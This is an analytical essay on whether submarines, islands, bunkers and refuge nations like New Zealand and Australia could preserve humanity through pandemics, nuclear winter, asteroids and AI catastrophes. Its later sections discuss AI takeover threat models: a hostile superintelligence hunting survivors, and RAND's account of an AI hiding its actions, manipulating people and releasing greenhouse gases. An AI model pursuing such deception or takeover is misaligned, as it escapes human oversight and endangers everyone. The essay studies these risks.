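Turchin and Green want to combine submarines, which suit short, intense catastrophes, with islands, which suit long, weak ones, and add a bunker. People on an island could feed themselves for generations if the soil were good enough, but they would be exposed to blasts, fires and heavy fallout. The bunker would protect them and their stores while the submarine kept another group safe at sea. Looters would find a bunker on an island harder to reach than one on a continent, so its occupants could open it more often, and seawater could cool it. Existing sites on some islands could reduce the digging needed. Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, has old coal mines, and Simushir, in Russia's Kuril Islands, has the remains of a Soviet submarine base, although Simushir is uninhabited and highly volcanic.

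The idea is sensible, but it requires a place that can do all three jobs, and the best islands for one job are often poor for another. Kerguelen is remote, but its port is shallow and its only dock is for barges, so a submarine whose hull was wearing out could get little repair work there. New Zealand has ports and engineers, but its law has barred nuclear-powered ships from its harbours since 1987.

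### Quarantine in 1918 and 2020

Turchin and Green's best historical evidence comes from the 1918 influenza pandemic. They write that New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths because of effective quarantine. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship from Auckland dock, and about a fifth of its people died. The two Samoas were about equally remote, so the difference in deaths came from how they treated arriving ships.

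COVID-19 provided a second test. Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams (2022) examined two places that kept cases very low for about two years, China and Western Australia. Western Australia is remote, but China has land borders with 14 countries and had the world's largest population. Both had a government that could seal its borders and a public that wanted to keep the virus out, and both kept trading heavily with the outside world. A pandemic refuge may therefore not need to be an island, or even very isolated.

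Both places lost control of the virus in 2022, however, after vaccines had become available. They had needed to hold out only until the vaccines arrived, while the rest of the world went on making medicines and buying their goods. In a pandemic that killed most people elsewhere, they would have neither outside medicines nor buyers, so being able to produce their own food and fuel would matter far more than it did in 2020.

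### From outposts to island nations

Boyd and Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, have focused on whole countries. In 2020 they ranked 20 island states as refuges from extreme pandemics, with Australia first, New Zealand close behind and Iceland third.

In 2022 they studied nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. They took the food that each country produces, reduced it by the losses that a climate and crop model predicted, and removed every country left with less than 2,200 kilocalories per person a day. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only five of 38 island nations remained.

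| Country | Food now (kcal per person per day) | Food in the worst case | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

These figures are from the preprint. Peer review changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions. The figures are also based on the assumption that governments share food evenly and that farmers still have fuel.

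Geography explains much of the result. *No Place to Hide?*, a review, points out that the Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states, that the hemisphere where a disaster starts usually loses more sunlight, and that the sea steadies an island's temperature. Kerguelen has the same advantages but is much colder than New Zealand, which could cool by up to 5°C in a severe nuclear winter, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. The same drop on Kerguelen would lower its average summer temperature to 2°C.

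Boyd and Wilson then compared countries on 13 measures, including energy, manufacturing, health security and political stability. Australia had the best average rank, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The average gives every measure equal weight, so internet use counts as much as food. The order of the countries is more informative than the size of the gaps between them. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands would have enough food but lack the infrastructure to sustain an industrial society without trade.

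Boyd and Wilson's case study of New Zealand is much less hopeful than Turchin and Green's account. The country could feed itself on what it now exports, and in the worst case its dairy exports alone would cover 142 per cent of the calories its people eat. But its farms, lorries and refrigerators depend on imported fuel and parts, and it closed its only oil refinery in 2022. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade the country could sink to something like an eighteenth-century farming society, about two hundred years behind the level Turchin and Green expected it to hold. Boyd and Wilson admit that their earlier work may not have stressed trade enough.

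If tens of millions of Australians can live through a nuclear winter, sixty people on Kerguelen add very little to humanity's chance of survival. The harder task for a nation serving as a refuge is to keep industry running. Boyd and Wilson recommend that New Zealand repeat its 1987 study of the effects of nuclear war, plan openly for the loss of trade and rehearse the plan. A tiny outpost would matter more in a pandemic that got past every national quarantine, but it would need families, farms and a way to leave, none of which Kerguelen has.

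## Which catastrophes could people survive in these refuges, and is AI among them?

A refuge matters only if a catastrophe leaves few or no survivors elsewhere but spares the people inside. Beckstead based his 2015 critique on this point.

He treats a refuge as useful only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive the start of it, and they then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could manage without them. He leaves aside how likely each catastrophe is and asks only whether a refuge would meet the other two conditions. In most cases he thinks it would not.

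Some catastrophes are overkill, meaning that people in a refuge would die too. Beckstead includes physics accidents that would destroy the planet, as well as alien invasion and runaway AI, because a powerful enemy could hunt down survivors. Others are underkill, meaning they are too weak to require a refuge. Hanson had included earthquakes because their severity roughly follows a power law, but Beckstead replies that rock breaks before it can store enough energy for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was far from a global catastrophe. Climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from space) could do such lasting damage that people in a refuge would have nowhere to return to.

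Beckstead finds only two catastrophes that might leave people in refuges as the sole survivors, and he doubts both. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. It would have to reach more than 100 peoples who avoid outsiders, perhaps by someone spraying them from the air. The other is an attack with cobalt bombs, nuclear weapons whose casing turns into radioactive cobalt-60. Nobody is publicly known to have built one, and two analyses found that the cobalt probably wouldn't spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

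### Turchin and Green's reply

Turchin and Green wrote in 2017 that new technology would make a catastrophic pandemic and widespread radioactive contamination much more likely within 20 years. An attacker might release many engineered diseases at once, which they call a multipandemic. They also wrote that Russia had returned to cobalt weapons with Status-6, a nuclear torpedo, and that attacks on nuclear power stations could spread radioactive material widely.

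A submarine would be a poor refuge from cobalt fallout. Turchin and Green think a submarine could last at most five years without an overhaul. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, so a crew that came ashore after five years would find about 52 per cent of the radioactivity left. It would take about 52 years to fall to a thousandth of its original level. The crew might find a coast that the fallout had missed, but then people already living there might have survived as well.

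Turchin and Green add several cases to Beckstead's two, including a temporary rise in surface temperatures to 50–70°C, enormous lava eruptions and poisoned air. They also think a submarine could escape a gamma-ray burst by moving to the far side of the Earth. But gamma rays travel at the speed of light, so they would arrive without warning, and the crew could avoid only what arrived later.

Their better argument is that a refuge could help even if it held only a few of the survivors. Thousands of people might survive a catastrophe but later die out because they were scattered, injured and unprepared. An organised crew with tools and seeds could bring them together. In the island paper, Turchin and Green add that complex technology may have arisen through rare events, so a community that preserved it could be hard to replace.

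Beckstead agrees with much of this. He thinks refuges are most promising in food crises and social collapse, where they would add little to the world's food or skills but might hold the only well-coordinated group with both. He doubted the value of refuges but called these two uses worth more study, so Turchin and Green misstate his view when they write in the island paper that he thought refuges useless.

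### What the asteroid figures show

Turchin and Green use asteroids to estimate roughly how often a refuge would matter. Asteroids about 10 km across are 30 times rarer than 1 km ones, and Turchin and Green take 100 km asteroids to be another 30 times rarer. They assume that refuges could determine whether anyone survives a 10 km impact and that nobody would survive a 100 km one. On those assumptions, roughly 97 per cent of impacts are underkill, refuges could help in 3 per cent, and 0.1 per cent are overkill.

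Nobody needs a refuge to survive the 97 per cent of impacts, so a fairer test of refuges is how many of the remaining impacts they would cover. Let L be the size at which people without refuges can no longer survive, and H the size at which refuges fail too. If each tenfold increase in size makes impacts 30 times rarer, the chance of one larger than s is proportional to s^(−1.48), because 10^1.48 is about 30. The share of impacts above L that refuges cover is then 1 − (L/H)^1.48.

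The answer depends heavily on how far apart L and H are. The last column uses 0.41 instead of 1.48, the exponent Hanson gives for war deaths, to show the effect of a curve that falls more slowly.

| Size at which refuges fail | Share covered, asteroid curve | Share covered, war-death curve |
|---|---|---|
| Same as L | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 times L | 45% | 15% |
| Twice L | 64% | 25% |
| 10 times L | 97% | 61% |

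Turchin and Green argue in the island paper that catastrophes become rarer so quickly as they get larger that people in refuges could survive many of the large ones. That is true if the gap between L and H is wide. But Beckstead objects that the gap is narrow, and Turchin and Green's calculation simply assumes that H is ten times L.

Even for asteroids, nobody knows the range of sizes for which refuges would prevent extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports that researchers disagree about whether some people would survive a 10 km impact. Turchin wrote in 2016 that no known shelter would help against an asteroid of 20 km or more. If nobody could survive a 10 km impact without a refuge, refuges would prevent extinction in 64 per cent of impacts that size or larger, but they would make no difference if people could survive without them up to 20 km. The question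 has little practical importance, since ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimated chance of one in 120,000 for an impact above 1 km in the coming century.

A deliberate attack might not follow this kind of curve. Unlike an asteroid, an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would choose a weapon for that purpose and, knowing about refuges, might plan for them too.

In 2018 Turchin gave a much lower estimate for islands, without a calculation, writing that they would probably allow survival in less than 1 per cent of all possible catastrophes. This doesn't contradict the 97 per cent in the table, because it also counts catastrophes that people would survive anyway.

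### Pathogens made with AI

Turchin and Green rate biological catastrophes, nuclear war and AI as the most probable of the disasters they consider. One way AI could contribute to a catastrophe is by helping people design a disease. Refuges would protect people as they would in any other engineered pandemic, but AI might make such an attack more likely or increase the number of pathogens involved.

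*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in his summary for Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that a disease killing 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

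Even a disease that left only about a hundred survivors in a city of a million would be underkill by that standard, because those survivors would not all be isolated from each other. Fewer than 3,000 people would remain in the world only if no more than about one person in 2.7 million survived.

However, Vermeer's team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. The attacker's main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which would have to be infected or killed in some other way. Submarine crews and islanders could be such communities, so an attack with engineered pathogens is the strongest case for Turchin and Green's refuges.

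A submarine can protect its crew from a disease only if nobody aboard is infected when it dives. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's "stealth" scenario and Turchin and Green's "secret contamination", someone might be. Crews change about every three months, so a disease that caused no symptoms for much longer than that could reach every boat before anyone knew of it. A permanently isolated crew would be safer but would eventually need replacements.

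Mirror bacteria would be harder to outlast. These are hypothetical synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to efforts to create them, arguing that they would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and resist the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If they became established in soil and water, a crew that came ashore five years later would still be in danger.

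Filtered air and safe food matter more against such an organism than a strong hull, and shelters on land can provide both. The EA Forum's *Refuges* topic page lists a December 2024 post whose title suggests that materials for a mirror-bacteria shelter might cost as little as about $10,000 a person. Refitting one submarine for 155 people at $1 billion would cost about $6.5 million a person. Even if labour, land and supplies made the shelters ten times as expensive, $1 billion would cover 10,000 people.

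The comparison is rough, since the low figure covers only materials and the shelters would give little protection from a nuclear blast. But if engineered disease is the best reason to build refuges, a submarine is an expensive way to guard against it. Beckstead guessed that ordinary biosecurity, nuclear security and ways to expand food production quickly after a disaster would do more good than shelters.

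### Robots that run out of power

In both papers, Turchin and Green describe an attack by machines that are dangerous but not especially intelligent. In the submarine paper, a computer virus with some AI in it turns self-driving cars, household robots and military drones against people. The attack ends once the machines run out of energy and can no longer make replacements, and a submarine in a remote part of the ocean could wait it out. In the island paper, a drone army receives a wrong command or is infected with a virus, and people on a tropical island survive until it runs out of batteries, fuel or ammunition.

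A submarine is hard to find, and much of the time it is cut off from the networks that a virus would use. Turchin and Green recommend limiting its internet connection. If nobody recharged or repaired the drones, a serving submarine might outlast them with the three or four months it can already manage. Drones with solar panels could last longer, and so could an army whose power stations and factories ran without people.

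But the weaknesses that make this attack survivable also make a refuge less necessary. Machines that soon ran out of fuel would probably miss many villages, farms and ships. Turchin and Green's islanders survive without any preparation because there are no robots nearby. For a special refuge to matter, the machines would have to reach almost everyone else but stop before reaching the refuge.

### Hostile superintelligence

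A hostile superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans, with goals that lead it to kill them or take what they need to live. In the submarine paper, Turchin and Green list it among the catastrophes that are "always overkill". In the island paper, they write that hunting down small, remote groups might be "too expensive for a hostile AI" if they posed it no immediate risk, though the AI's calculation might change over time.

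Turchin and Green do not explain the difference between the papers. The two may be consistent if the AI in the submarine paper, which they call "malicious", would try to kill people however much effort it took, while the AI in the island paper would consider whether the effort was worthwhile. But the island paper gives only a reason why the AI might delay killing them.

How long the AI would wait depends partly on how easily it could search for refuges. A thousand long-range drones that each checked three islands a day would cover the Earth's million or so islands in a year, and Kerguelen's research station already appears on maps. A submarine would be harder to find, but it would probably have to surface or seek repairs within about five years.

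The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, its reply to RAND, that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population. Once an AI had control of the world, the group argues, it could kill the remaining humans by any means and over any length of time.

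An AI might also have a reason to look for survivors. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, argues that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them is probably easier than guarding against a rival. A submarine crew with seeds and fishing nets could not build a superintelligence. But a refuge is meant to rebuild civilisation, and its people would look more dangerous the more they succeeded, so the AI might leave them alone only while they stayed few and poor.

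### Ruin without a search

An AI could also kill people in refuges without looking for them. Vermeer's team found that a few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases, less than the plastic humanity makes each year, could make the whole Earth too hot to live on. The gases last for hundreds or thousands of years. An island would offer no escape, and a submarine would run out of supplies long before the climate recovered.

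Vermeer thinks it would be very hard for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need that goal, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. He writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

Others dispute the need for that goal. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent writer on AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that rushing to build smarter-than-human AI would most likely lead it to consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process. ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes an AI that changes the environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to human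 survival. Human extinction would then be a side effect, and hiding would not prevent it. A submarine needs the ocean to cool its reactor, so a large enough rise in sea temperature would disable it wherever it was.

### If the AI leaves survivors

According to *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, a participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk reported that the difficulty of killing nearly all humans was perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open, among other questions, whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of humans, would succeed in overthrowing humanity, according to a review in Lawfare. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a global disaster does not by itself imply extinction, so an argument for extinction must also explain why scattered people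 could not survive and adapt.

These reasons make extinction by AI seem less likely, but most of them do little to strengthen the case for refuges. If humanity survives because people are numerous and widely spread, or because the AI chooses to spare them, it may not need refuges. A commenter replying to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than 99 per cent. In the remaining cases, most people might survive without hiding.

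A refuge could keep people alive if an AI killed most of humanity and ignored the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humans live on but lose all meaningful influence over the future. A hundred people on an island might survive but be permanently disempowered, because they could rebuild only as far as the AI allowed.

Refuges would have a better chance against an AI that destroyed civilisation before it could manage without humans. If the AI still relied on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, it might break down soon after killing them, and those hidden in refuges could come out. This scenario requires the AI to kill almost everyone outside the refuges before it fails.
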